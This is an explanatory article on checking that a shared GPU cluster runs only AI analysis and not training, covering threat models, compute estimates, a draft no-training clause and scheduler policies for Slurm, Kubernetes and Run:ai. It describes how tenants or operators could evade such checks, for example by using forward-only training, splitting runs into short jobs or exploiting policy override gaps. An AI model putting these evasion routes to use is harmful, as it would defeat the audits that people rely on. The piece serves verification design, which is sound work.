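# Verifying that a shared AI compute cluster is used for analysis and not for training

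## What a no-training claim says and who might break it

AI researchers often share computers. A university, government institute or company buys a large set of processors, and many teams take turns using them to study existing AI models. They test what a model can do, look for dangerous behaviour, or record its internal activity while it answers questions. The teams could also use the same processors to train a new model. An outside party, such as a funder, a regulator or another government, may want to know that none of them did.

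A no-training claim is a statement by the operator, the party that runs the machines, that no job on them produced a new or changed model over a given period, apart from agreed exceptions. The auditor is the outside party that checks the claim. Tenants are the teams that submit jobs but do not control the hardware or the system software. Papers on the subject often call the operator the "prover" and the auditor the "verifier".

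### Machines, jobs and models

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that performs huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, and these operations make up nearly all the work of running or training a modern AI model. A node is a single server, often with eight GPUs, and a GPU cluster is a set of nodes on a fast shared network. Tenants submit a job, specifying a program, a number of GPUs and a time limit, and the job scheduler usually chooses the nodes. The scheduler is software, such as Slurm, that queues jobs and either places them on free nodes or refuses them.

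The model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. In inference, the GPUs take text split into word fragments called tokens, combine it with the weights layer by layer, and produce a prediction. This process is called a forward pass, and it does not change the weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a proposal for auditing commercial AI services, likewise treats inference as computation with no backward pass and no change to the parameters.

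A training step consists of a forward pass, a backward pass that computes how the prediction error would change if each weight changed slightly, and an update that adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After enough steps, the weights make up a different model. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, often with the data needed to resume training. Some methods, such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leave the original weights unchanged and train only an adapter, which is a small set of added weights that changes how the model behaves. The resulting file can be a tiny fraction of the model's size, but it still counts as a changed model under the claim.

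### What training costs

A model with N parameters takes about 2ND arithmetic operations to run inference on D tokens of text and about 6ND to train on them. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives these estimates per token, and EleutherAI's *transformer math* splits the training total into 2ND for the forward pass and 4ND for the backward pass.

The factor of three comes from counting matrix multiplications, as the appendix to *CWM* (2025) does. In the forward pass, each weight is applied to each token once, which takes one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass computes gradients with respect to the weights, which are used to update them, and gradients with respect to the layer's inputs, which are used to compute the previous layer's gradients. Each set takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so the total per weight and token is about 2 + 2 + 2 =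 6 operations, three times the forward pass alone. When a job trains only an adapter, most of the weight gradients aren't needed and the total falls closer to 4ND.

The estimate leaves out attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones and whose compute per token grows with the length of the text. Attention adds as much compute as the 2N term once the text's length in tokens is about twelve times the model's width, according to the formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. For a model of width 4,096, that length is around 49,000 tokens, which long-document analysis can easily reach.

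An auditor who knows only how many operations a job used can't tell whether it was training. Training a model on one billion tokens takes as many operations as running inference with it on three billion. Some analysis methods also run backward passes without changing any weights, so a backward pass doesn't prove that a job was training.

To show the scale, this section uses an invented cluster of 128 nodes with eight H100s each (the H100 is a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia), or 1,024 GPUs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) counts an H100 at 10^15 operations per second, which gives the whole cluster about 8.8 × 10^22 operations a day at peak. Real jobs reach only part of that peak, so the times below are minimums. The operation counts for the three well-known older models are Shavit's, and the first row applies 6ND to an ordinary fine-tuning job (further training of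 an existing model).

| Training job | Operations | Time on the whole example cluster | Share of its 30-day capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning 8 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10^19 | 47 seconds | 0.002% |
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 3.6 days | 12% |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10^23 | 6.5 days | 22% |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 29 days | 96% |

Even a minimally attentive operator would notice a PaLM-sized training run on this cluster, but the fine-tuning job would take a single node only an hour and forty minutes.

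### Three cases of who might cheat

How much an auditor has to check depends on who might be lying. If the tenant might be lying but the operator is honest, the auditor can rely on everything the operator controls: the scheduler and its records, the network switches, the storage system, and the GPU telemetry (readings such as power, memory use and temperature). The auditor can't trust the code, the files or the description of the job's purpose, because the tenant supplies them. An honest operator can still misconfigure its systems, and if a tenant obtains administrator rights, the auditor can no longer assume those systems are reliable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that a cloud provider should normally notice a violation on its own machines before an outside auditor does, so a prompt report suggests that the tenant is to blame, while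 a failure to report suggests that the provider was complicit.

A dishonest operator is a much harder opponent because it controls the same records. It can edit logs, replace the telemetry software, or leave a node off the inventory. Shavit models such a party as a "covert adversary", one that will break the rule only if it can still look compliant afterwards. Signed firmware (low-level software that the chip accepts only with the maker's cryptographic signature) and attestation (the chip's own signed record of what software it is running) may be enough to deter most operators. But Shavit reports a general view among hardware security specialists that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat both. Shavit therefore proposes inspecting a random sample of chips afterwards, since most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide. The auditor can thus trust only equipment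 that it installed or examined itself, and records that the operator had to commit to before knowing which ones the auditor would ask for. A domestic regulator can also use civil and criminal penalties against a company that it catches.

The adversary may also be a state that controls everything on site. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes a government that colludes with all of its domestic companies and has the best hacking capability in the world. It permanently distrusts any digital chip that the relying side did not make and assemble at home, and any software that this side neither wrote at home nor can verify mathematically. Verification therefore cannot be built on ordinary attestation, which depends on the chipmaker's supply chain. The remaining measures are mostly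 physical: a guarded perimeter, monitoring of who enters and what they touch, sensors for stray radio or acoustic signals, continuous observation of cabling, and analog parts simple enough for inspectors from both sides to examine. The inspected state also has reason to distrust the auditor, which may be a rival state that wants to steal the models.

Cankaya considers a covert adversary somewhat easier to deter. An attacker who doesn't mind discovery can keep trying, but one who has to stay hidden fails the first time it is caught, so several imperfect checks together may deter cheating that no single check would reliably catch. This works only if a detection is credible evidence of cheating. A record might fail to match because of cheating, a flaw in the checking software or a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory, and a state that can pass off its cheating as a malfunction has less to fear.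 Cankaya therefore wants the parties to measure the ordinary fault rate beforehand and agree on how an investigation escalates.

Most published designs are meant to detect violations by states or powerful companies. The operator of a shared research cluster will more often need to guard against its own tenants, and much of what makes those designs expensive is probably unnecessary for that.

### Why absence is hard to show

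A no-training claim covers every GPU in every hour of the period, including jobs that nobody listed. Proving it therefore takes more evidence than showing that training happened, for which one checkpoint and a matching log are enough. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes the operator's task as proving that no undeclared workloads ran on the cluster.

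Baker and colleagues break the problem into parts. Declared jobs must match the operator's description and obey the rule, no undeclared jobs may have run on the known machines, and there must be no hidden machines. A rational cheat will violate whichever condition gives the lowest chance of detection, so studying the declared jobs carefully achieves little if nobody examines the GPUs that were supposedly idle. A claim about one named cluster doesn't cover hidden machines, which makes it much easier to verify but also less useful. For example, the claim remains true if a tenant collects a model's answers on the cluster and trains on them somewhere else.

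Permitted and forbidden work also share the same equipment. *Proving the Negative*, an essay in War on the Rocks, compares this to biological weapons, where a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent. The essay's other precedent is the 1963 negotiation over a ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides bargained over on-site inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political rather than seismological judgements about how much doubt to accept, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. Inspections also created opportunities for espionage. The same trade-off applies to a cluster, because the readings that would reassure an auditor can also reveal what the tenants are working on.

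The proposals by Baker and colleagues and by Shavit fit a small cluster least well in the scale of training they cover. Baker and colleagues limit their study to thousands of high-end chips working for several months, and they expect smaller activity to fall within the error margins of sensors such as power meters. They think that features built into the chips, or devices that tap the network, might do better. Shavit also excludes small-scale training, and says that fine-tuning large existing models can do real harm and that the framework would miss it. A claim that no job produced *any* new or changed model is therefore stricter than anything these proposals set out to verify.

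Smaller training runs are harder to detect under Shavit's sampling scheme, in which each chip saves a fingerprint of the weights in its memory at random moments, on average once every ten days. For an owner of 1,000 H100s, 29 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a PaLM-sized run within 30 days of its end. The same chance of catching a smaller, GPT-3-sized run would require 243 inspections a year. The fine-tuning job in the table, which uses one eight-GPU node for 100 minutes, would have only about a 5% chance of leaving any fingerprint.

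### Four kinds of evidence

An operator can try to show that the system blocked training. The scheduler refuses jobs that break the rule, limits on GPU-hours and network traffic keep any training that gets past it small, and the refusal log records each rejected job with the rule it broke. Submitting a known training job on purpose, as a positive control, tests whether the barrier works. Barriers can also be physical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and an outside connection that can carry the text of answers but is too slow for the updates of a large distributed training run. This would not stop the training of a model small enough to train inside one group. A scheduler has a different weakness, because it accepts or refuses jobs largely by their appearance.

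Another approach is to search storage and outgoing traffic for checkpoints and adapters left by training. One unexplained checkpoint could disprove the claim, but finding nothing wouldn't prove it, because the tenant may have deleted the file, disguised it or moved it off the cluster before the search.

The auditor can measure whether the machines were doing something other than training, instead of looking for the product of training. Power draw, memory use and network traffic all give evidence of what work is running. Scher and Thiergart think that classifying jobs from outside measurements such as power is likely to be difficult when the adversary is a state, but perhaps feasible if the auditor gets temporary access to the code and can learn what honest jobs look like. If the operator is honest, the readings are real, and the tenant can manipulate them only by changing the job it runs.

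The fourth kind of evidence is a full account of the cluster's compute, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls "compute accounting". The operator proves that none of its listed jobs contributed to a forbidden run and that together they add up to everything the machines could have done. Only this kind of evidence addresses jobs that nobody thought to look for. It is difficult to make precise enough, because the compute left unaccounted for has to be smaller than the violation, and the fine-tuning job on the example cluster uses 1/55,000 of a month's capacity.

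### Who has asked for this, and whether anyone does it

The idea of proving which training runs took place, to help show that a rule-breaking one did not, goes back to Shavit's 2023 paper. Scher and Thiergart later gave three example goals, one of which was to verify that known computing facilities are not conducting a large training run. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, worked out six largely independent layers of verification, from features in the chips to whistleblower programmes. All of them were writing about governments and the largest AI projects, and all acknowledged that their proposals were not fully ready for use. Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of their approaches first needed years of research and development.

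According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, lists "only being used for inference and not training" among the claims such tools might prove. In November, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) proposed that AI companies log all their computing by type of work and have a third party audit the published totals. This is still a proposal. Six companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) describes the auditors' task as monitoring the safety of models, which is different from checking that a cluster was not used for training.

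As of early December 2026, no operator appears to have made an audited no-training claim about a cluster. The closest example is a test installation described in Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. The project is inside a government-funded research institute, on a cluster with live workloads, and one example of a claim to test is "this cluster ran only inference during the reporting period". The first version covers two servers with eight H100s each. It compares each job's declaration with telemetry, among other checks, and the institute's own team will attack the system under a test plan that Lucid does not see in advance. Lucid promises to publish the results, including failures, and says that this is "not a treaty-grade verification stack".

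One of Lucid's targets is to estimate computing from power readings with an error of at most 10%. That would be respectable for a meter, but a 10% error across the example cluster for a month would be enough computing for most of a GPT-3-sized training run, or for several thousand fine-tuning jobs.

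## Writing a rule that separates analysis from training

An auditor can't check a no-training claim until the auditor and the operator agree on which jobs count as training. The everyday meaning of the word isn't enough on a research cluster, because many tenants who only want to study a language model train something in the process, and others compute gradients without training anything. If the definition is left until the auditor has found a suspicious job, the operator will have a strong incentive to choose one that excludes that job.

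### What interpretability researchers train

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers record activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next while the model processes text, and look for patterns in them. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property of the text from its activations, such as whether the text is in French. It may have only a few thousand parameters. Probes are the simplest helper models, which are models that researchers train solely to study another model.

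A sparse autoencoder is a much larger helper that turns a list of activations x into a longer list of features, f = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc), where σ sets weak features to zero. It then rebuilds the activations as x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to make the error ‖x − x̂‖² small while keeping few features active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will match something a person can name. The language model's own weights never change, but the autoencoder goes through ordinary training steps, so a detector that looks for training steps will flag it.

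This work can take a lot of compute. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, or about 6.3 × 10^22 operations. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), gives the figure as about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, one of the models studied. The example cluster would need at least 17 hours to do the same work. The project used about 1,300 times as much compute as the fine-tuning job in the opening table, which a no-training claim is supposed to rule out.

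A single helper can also be large. Gemma 2 9B represents each token with 3,584 numbers per layer, and its widest autoencoders have about a million features, so the two matrices in each hold about 7.5 billion parameters, nearly as many as the model itself. At the small end, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that training one autoencoder took about 24 hours on one A100, an older data-centre GPU.

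Lieberum and colleagues also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, because storing them for weeks costs far less than computing them again. At two bytes per weight, that space could hold more than a million copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, so a checkpoint stored there would be hard to notice. The successor, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about five times as much stored data (approximately 110 petabytes) and over 1 trillion trained parameters, but gives no total for compute.

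McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, describe a step that is harder to classify. They tuned a few of their autoencoders by sending gradients through the language model. They put the rebuilt activations back into the forward pass and penalised any difference between the model's predictions with and without them. Adapter training also sends gradients through a frozen model, but its aim is to change the model's predictions rather than preserve them. Power and memory readings probably won't show which aim a job has, so someone has to read the code.

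### Four places to draw the line

The simplest rule bans the backward pass. It would forbid nearly all the work just described, along with attribution methods, which use gradients to estimate how much each internal feature contributed to an answer, without updating the model. It would still allow training methods that need only forward passes, and any direct arithmetic on the weights. An operator can enforce the rule fairly easily on honest tenants by switching off gradient computation in the standard software. An auditor who doesn't trust the software would have to infer backward passes from GPU measurements.

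A rule can instead ban any change to a language model's weights. Such a rule needs no exception for probes and autoencoders. The auditor can compare cryptographic hashes of the weight file from before and after a job. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any weight does. But matching hashes show only that the stored file is unchanged, and the tenant may have trained a copy in memory or a separate adapter. A strict reading of the rule also forbids ablation, a common experiment in which researchers zero out part of a model to see what stops working.

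Regulators have mostly drawn the line by amount of compute. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists a third of 10^23 operations as the general figure. Used as a cluster limit, that figure would block Gemma Scope, an analysis project that took almost twice that much compute when counted as a whole, and allow the example fine-tuning job, which would use about one 700th of it. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports cases in which fine-tuning rapidly changed a model's capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute.

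The amount of compute a tenant uses is easy to observe on a shared cluster because the scheduler records GPU-hours. Legislators have less information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, US and UK approaches all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. The remaining problem for a cluster is that a tenant can divide one run into many small jobs.

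The last option is to control output by forbidding any weights to leave the cluster. An auditor can monitor outgoing traffic and removable storage. However, the rule would forbid publishing helper models, which was the purpose of Gemma Scope. It would also allow a tenant to train a model, use it on the cluster for months and delete it before the audit.

A ban on changed weights fits the operator's claim best, because the operator denies producing a new or changed model. The definition of a change has to cover more than changes to the original file. Compute limits and export checks are still useful as conditions on exceptions and as evidence.

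### Training that resembles inference

The rule should clearly count LoRA as training, even though the original weights stay frozen. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA adapters match full fine-tuning on datasets of the size typical after a model's initial training. Hugging Face's guide to reproducing that work, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, puts the compute at about 67% of full fine-tuning, in line with the estimates of 4ND for LoRA and 6ND for full fine-tuning. A rule that exempted adapters would therefore exempt most of the fine-tuning that tenants are likely to want.

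Reinforcement learning combines inference and training. The model generates many answers, a program or another model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Generation takes most of the time. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) collects measurements in which generation took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of each step's time. In the main stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), the median step for the 8-billion-parameter model took 462 seconds, of which generation took 373. In a representative step of about 413 seconds in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), the weight update took about 10 seconds.

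The update takes a larger share of the operations than of the time. *Learning-Zone Energy* (2026) assigns 4 operations per parameter and token to generating and scoring the answers and 6 to the update, so the update is 60% of the arithmetic. Generation takes a larger share of the time because it produces one token at a time and leaves much of the GPU's arithmetic capacity idle. A rule that allowed "mainly inference" jobs would therefore permit or forbid the same job depending on whether the auditor counted seconds or operations. The tenant can also lower the update's share of the operations. *Learning-Zone Energy* proposes updating on only 40% of the groups of answers, which reduces that share to 2.4 operations in 6.4, or 38%. The rule shouldn't depend on the update's share, because one update is enough to change the model.

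The weight update can happen outside the cluster. According to *ReFlow* (2026), recent systems increasingly run generation and updating in parallel on separate machines. A cluster could host only generation, and every job on it would be genuine inference. One sign of this setup is that the model keeps changing, because the generating machines need fresh weights from the trainer. If tenants may load only models from a register of approved hashes, the operator will see a request to approve each new version.

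A register does not help when the tenant generates text with a fixed model and trains another model on it elsewhere. The text can carry much of what a model has learned. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) treats the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning as a second record of that learning, alongside the weights. At two bytes per token, the billion tokens of the example fine-tuning job would fill only 2 gigabytes.

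Regulators have not settled how to count inference that generates training data. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) says the AI Act's compute threshold does not address inference. However, PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission counts the generation of synthetic data towards training compute. This use is hard to identify on a cluster because ordinary evaluation produces the same kind of text, and the operator can't observe what a recipient does with it. The operator can limit exports and forbid tenants to generate training data for others, but it shouldn't claim to have verified what happened to the text afterwards.

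A ban on backward passes does not stop training that uses only forward passes. In the simplest form of such training, the program picks a random direction d in the space of weights θ and measures the model's error L a small distance ε either way along it. The slope along that direction is c = [L(θ + εd) − L(θ − εd)] / 2ε, and the program changes the weights by −ηcd, where η sets the step size. Each measurement requires only a forward pass. A single direction gives a poor estimate of the best change, so the method needs many steps.

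In *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Li and Ding (2026) ran such steps through vLLM, a standard program for serving models. On Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, a complete training step took 92.99 milliseconds and matching inference took 91.93, a difference of 1.16%. Training stored the accumulated changes in small added matrices and left the base weights frozen, so a hash of the base model would have matched throughout. The training requests also shared GPU batches with ordinary requests from other users. Li and Ding tested learning mostly on short classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, so their results are only modest evidence of what the method can teach a model.

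Evolution strategies try N random variations ε_n of the weights, give each a reward R_n, and move the weights by an average of the variations weighted by reward, (α/N) Σ R_n ε_n, where α again sets the step size. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) adjusted all the weights of models with up to 8 billion parameters this way, using only 30 variations per step. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by arithmetic, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 8.1% to 61.2%, compared with 51.3% for their best reinforcement learning run.

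*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) reports forward-only training at up to 91% of the speed of pure inference. It also describes training a small language model from scratch, with populations of up to 1,048,576 variations per update, and concludes that methods with only two measurements per update are unsuitable for training from scratch. For now, forward-only training seems to threaten a no-training claim mainly through fine-tuning, which already takes little compute. *GRZO* (2026) reports tuning an 8-billion-parameter model for a single task in 4 to 8 hours on one eight-GPU server. The compute needed is still falling. *ENGINE* (2026) matched an earlier method's best accuracy with up to 2.6 times fewer forward passes.

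Weight editing and model merging need almost no compute. An editor writes new values into selected weights, for example to replace a stored fact. A merge combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging. Averaging two 8-billion-parameter models takes about 16 billion operations, as many as one of them needs to process a single token. No compute limit or GPU meter could catch that, and a tenant could do it on an ordinary computer. The cluster becomes useful when the tenant wants to score many candidate merges and combine the best into new candidates, which Qiu and colleagues list as an established line of research. That search is an evolution strategy with merging recipes in place of random variations, and the rule should treat it like any other evolution strategy.

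Ablation and forward-only training both alter weights in memory and measure the result. In an ordinary ablation study, each altered copy starts from the original weights and the researcher keeps only the measurement, whereas a training program keeps the change and builds on it. This distinction holds for every method above because it doesn't depend on how the program computes the change.

The rule also prohibits some legitimate work. Automated circuit search looks for the smallest part of a model that can do a task. It removes connections one after another and keeps each removal that barely affects the output. Because these changes accumulate, the tenant would need an exception. Some safety evaluators also fine-tune a model to find out what it could do if someone misused it. Under a strict clause, they would have to do that work on another cluster.

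### A model clause

The following wording puts these decisions into a form that an operator could adopt. Its two numerical limits are starting points for negotiation.

1. Tenants may run only models on the cluster's register, which lists a hash of each model's weights and of any adapter. The operator approves each addition.
2. No job may train a model, except under paragraphs 4 and 5. Training is any process, by whatever method, that computes new parameters affecting a generative model's output and keeps them for a later update, job or user. Parameters include adapters and learned vectors that a program adds to a model's inputs or activations.
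3. Analysis is running, measuring or temporarily altering a registered model without keeping such parameters. An analysis job may run backward passes if the tenant declares them. Every altered copy must start from registered weights, and the job must delete it at the end.
4. Tenants may train helper models that read a registered model's activations and cannot generate text. A helper needs a permit if it has more than one million parameters, if its training sends gradients through a registered model, or if its output enters one. The permit fixes the training target, compute and storage, and names the person who reviewed the code. Nobody may use a model with a helper inside it for other work.
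5. A search that keeps changes to a registered model from one step to the next needs a permit. The permit must state what the search measures, and the job must delete the altered model at the end.
6. No job may generate text or scores for a training run elsewhere. A tenant who exports more than ten million tokens of generated text in a month needs a permit that names the recipient and the purpose.
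7. The operator lists every permit, and the compute used under it, in the no-training claim.

Some of these paragraphs are much easier to audit than others. Hashes and permit records are easy to inspect. To check a helper's training target, an auditor must read the code and confirm that the job ran it. An auditor cannot determine the purpose of exported text, and ten million tokens is enough for a small fine-tune, so paragraph 6 is more a duty on tenants than something the operator can prove.

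| Job | Decision | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running benchmarks or fixed prompts | Allowed | Registered model |
| Recording activations | Allowed | Within the tenant's storage limit |
| Attribution with backward passes | Allowed | Declared, with no update |
| Ablation or a temporary weight edit | Allowed | Each copy starts from registered weights; none kept |
| Training a probe | Allowed | At most one million parameters; no gradients through the language model |
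| Training a large sparse autoencoder | Permit | Fixed compute and storage; code review if gradients pass through the language model |
| Automated circuit search | Permit | Changes accumulate, but the job deletes the altered model |
| Exporting generated text in bulk | Permit | Named recipient; not for training |
| Fine-tuning, including LoRA and forward-only methods | Refused | Keeps new parameters |
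| Reinforcement learning, including the generating half alone | Refused | Updates a model here or serves a training run elsewhere |
| Saving an edited or merged language model | Refused | Produces a changed model, however little compute it takes |

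## Configuring the job scheduler to refuse training jobs

The model clause forbids fine-tuning, but a tenant can still start a fine-tuning job with an ordinary command unless something on the cluster blocks it. The job scheduler is the obvious place to block such jobs, because nearly every job passes through it before reaching a GPU.

### From submission to GPU

On a Slurm cluster, a tenant usually writes a batch script, which lists the commands to run and the resources they need. The tenant's request goes to the controller, the central program that manages the queue. Before creating the job, the controller can pass the request to the operator's submit script, which accepts, changes or refuses it. According to the *Job Submit Plugin API*, a manual from Slurm's developer SchedMD, the controller runs this script whichever command the tenant used to submit the job. CoreWeave, a commercial GPU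 cloud, supports the same kind of script, so an operator that rents its machines can use one too.

The script receives only the values that the tenant stated, before Slurm fills in any defaults. A rule that refuses requests for more than one node may therefore accept a request that leaves the node count blank. SchedMD gives a sample rule that fixes this by making tenants state the number. Tenants can also write the same request in several ways. They can ask for GPUs per node or per job, and for memory per node, per GPU or per core, and each choice puts the number in a different field. *Enforcing relative resource restrictions in submission script* (Baney, 2024), from the University of Maryland, lists four differently worded requests that a rule had to catch in order to refuse jobs that took too much memory or too many processor cores for each GPU.

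The script also has to be fast, because the controller holds internal locks while the script runs. This limit probably rules out any serious analysis of the tenant's code at this stage.

Slurm then checks requests that pass the submit script against its resource limits. An operator can attach these limits to a user, an account or a quality of service (QOS), which is a named set of limits and priorities for jobs. A QOS might allow each job eight GPUs and four hours. SchedMD's *Resource Limits* explains that Slurm does not enforce these limits until the operator turns on a setting that is off by default.

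Even with enforcement on, Slurm usually leaves a job that exceeds a QOS limit waiting in the queue. In *Job remains "PENDING" with reason "QOSMaxGRESPerUser"* (Gestió Servidors, 2025), an administrator had limited each user to one GPU and found that requests for two stayed in the queue indefinitely. Another administrator suggested the DenyOnLimit flag, which rejects such jobs at submission, according to SchedMD's *Quality of Service (QOS)*. The difference matters to an auditor because a waiting job leaves no record of a refusal and can start as soon as someone raises the limit. The same document lists flags that let a QOS override the time and node limits of a partition (a group of nodes with shared settings), which an auditor who reads only the partition's limits could miss.

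Kubernetes, the other common system, runs programs in containers, which package a program with the libraries it needs. Its API server receives every request to create or change something on the cluster and can check the request against admission rules before carrying it out. An example rule in Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* allows at most five copies of a program. A rule has no effect until the operator adds a binding, a second object that sets where the rule applies and what happens when a request breaks it. The binding can deny the request, or it can just warn the user or add a note to the audit log, in which case the rule doesn't stop the job. If the rule itself fails to run, Kubernetes refuses the request by default, but the operator can choose a setting called "Ignore" that lets it through.

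According to the *GPU Service Policies* of the Edinburgh International Data Facility (EIDF), its Kubernetes GPU service automatically rejects any job without its project's queue label, which makes all jobs go through one queueing system.

Run:ai, Nvidia's scheduling platform for Kubernetes, comes closest to having a single setting that blocks training. It sorts jobs into workspaces, standard training, distributed training and inference, and administrators can set different rules for each. Nvidia's *Policies and Rules* says that the rules apply whether a tenant submits a job through the web page, the command line or a program. Rules can also target specific job types, such as PyTorchJob, a Kubernetes job type for training with PyTorch, the most widely used software for building and training models. Nvidia's *Supported Workload Types Policies* adds that administrators can set rules for specific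 job types only one project at a time, so someone has to remember to add them to each new project. If someone changes the platform's description of a job type, an existing rule may stop working properly, and its status changes from "Ready" to "Degraded".

But a job's type depends on the purpose that the tenant states. NVIDIA describes the workspace as the place where models are "explored, tuned, and refined", so if an operator blocks both training types but leaves workspaces open, it mostly blocks jobs labeled as training, and tenants can still train models in workspaces.

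### An example policy

The policy below is for the example cluster's main queue. It uses plain notation, which an operator would have to translate into its own scheduler's settings.

```
# Analysis queue.
# The scheduler applies these rules at submission
# and again whenever anyone changes the job.

1 image:     on the approved list, matched by hash   # every container in the job
2 models:    registered models only, read-only       # results go to a separate folder
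3 nodes:     at most 1, stated in the request        # up to eight GPUs
4 time:      at most 4 hours, stated in the request  # no extensions
5 chaining:  no job may start, requeue or wait for another job

if a check fails to run:  refuse the job
exempt users:             none    # repairs and permits have their own queues
log:                      every decision, with the rule number
```

An image is the file from which a container starts. Rule 1 stops tenants from bringing their own ready-made training software. The rule has to cover every container in a job, including those that run only during start-up and those added later for debugging. An example policy from Kubernetes (2026), written to block containers with special privileges, checks all of these. Rule 1 gives limited protection because an image for interpretability work needs PyTorch, which can also train models. The rule mostly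 hinders researchers who need newly released libraries.

On Run:ai, the auditor should also check who can override the cluster's list of images. Cluster-wide rules take priority for security and compute settings, but a project's rules take priority for other settings. NVIDIA's *Policy YAML Reference* doesn't list the image field under security or compute, so a project administrator may be able to override the cluster's list.

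Rule 2 protects the registered weights from overwriting and keeps unregistered models out of shared storage. It works only if tenants can't attach their own storage. On a second, more restricted cluster, EIDF automatically denies users' attempts to create storage volumes, and administrators create them on request. A tenant can still train a copy in memory, and could save a checkpoint in the space that every job needs for its results. Honest users who want to study a model released that morning, or one that they fine-tuned elsewhere, have to wait for the operator to register it.

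Rule 3 prevents a single job from spreading a large training run over many nodes. The eight H100s in a node have 640 GB of memory in total. The open model Llama 3.1 405B takes about 810 GB at two bytes per weight, so a researcher who wants to study it at that precision needs two nodes and therefore a permit.

Rule 4 limits how much computation one job can do by stopping it after four hours. At peak speed, one node can perform about 1.2 × 10^20 operations in that time, so a GPT-3-sized run would need more than 2,700 such jobs. Four hours is strict by the standards of research clusters. EIDF's main GPU service allows 35 days, and its restricted cluster stops jobs after five days by default. Training a sparse autoencoder can take a day on one older GPU, and large evaluations can run overnight. Tenants would have to split such work into shorter jobs or apply for a permit. The next section, on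 capping GPU-hours, covers the choice of four hours and of a monthly total.

Rule 5 exists because a tenant can get around a four-hour limit by having each job start the next one from a saved state. Slurm's submit script can detect a declared dependency, where one job waits for another to finish. To stop a running job from submitting its own successor, the operator also has to refuse submissions that come from compute nodes. These restrictions break a common, innocent workflow in which one job records activations, a second trains a probe on them and a third tests the probe. A tenant can still get around the limit by submitting a new job by hand every four hours.

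Training jobs that have a permit need their own queue. For example, a team permitted to train a large autoencoder might get one node for three days. The team would include its permit number in each request, and the scheduler could refuse any request whose number was missing or expired. If the operator instead suspends the ordinary rules while the team trains, every other tenant can train too.

### Declared purpose and actual computation

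The scheduler judges a job by what the tenant declares and requests. It does not see what the code computes after it starts.

A job that requests one node for four hours, with an approved image and a registered 8-billion-parameter model, could be an evaluation or the fine-tuning job from the opening table. The fine-tuning job takes 100 minutes at peak speed, so it fits within the four-hour limit if the GPUs reach about 42% of their peak. A LoRA version uses about two-thirds of the compute, so it needs only 28%. The request would look identical in all three cases, and the example policy would accept it.

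Keeping a copy of the batch script helps a little. Slurm can store it in the accounting database if the operator enables that option, according to SchedMD's manual for Slurm's main configuration file, *slurm.conf*. However, a batch script often does little more than start a program in the tenant's own folder, and the tenant can edit that program after submitting the job and before it starts.

The operator could go further and approve programs instead of purposes. NVIDIA documents that Run:ai policies can restrict the command a container runs and its arguments. If the operator also keeps the program in a read-only image and reviews its code, the scheduler's decision depends more closely on what the job will actually compute. This would work well for a standard set of benchmarks that many teams run unchanged, but it would be very frustrating for interpretability researchers, who may rewrite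 their code ten times in an afternoon. A sensible compromise is to have one queue for reviewed programs and another for tenants' own code, and to spend most of the effort on measuring GPUs in the second.

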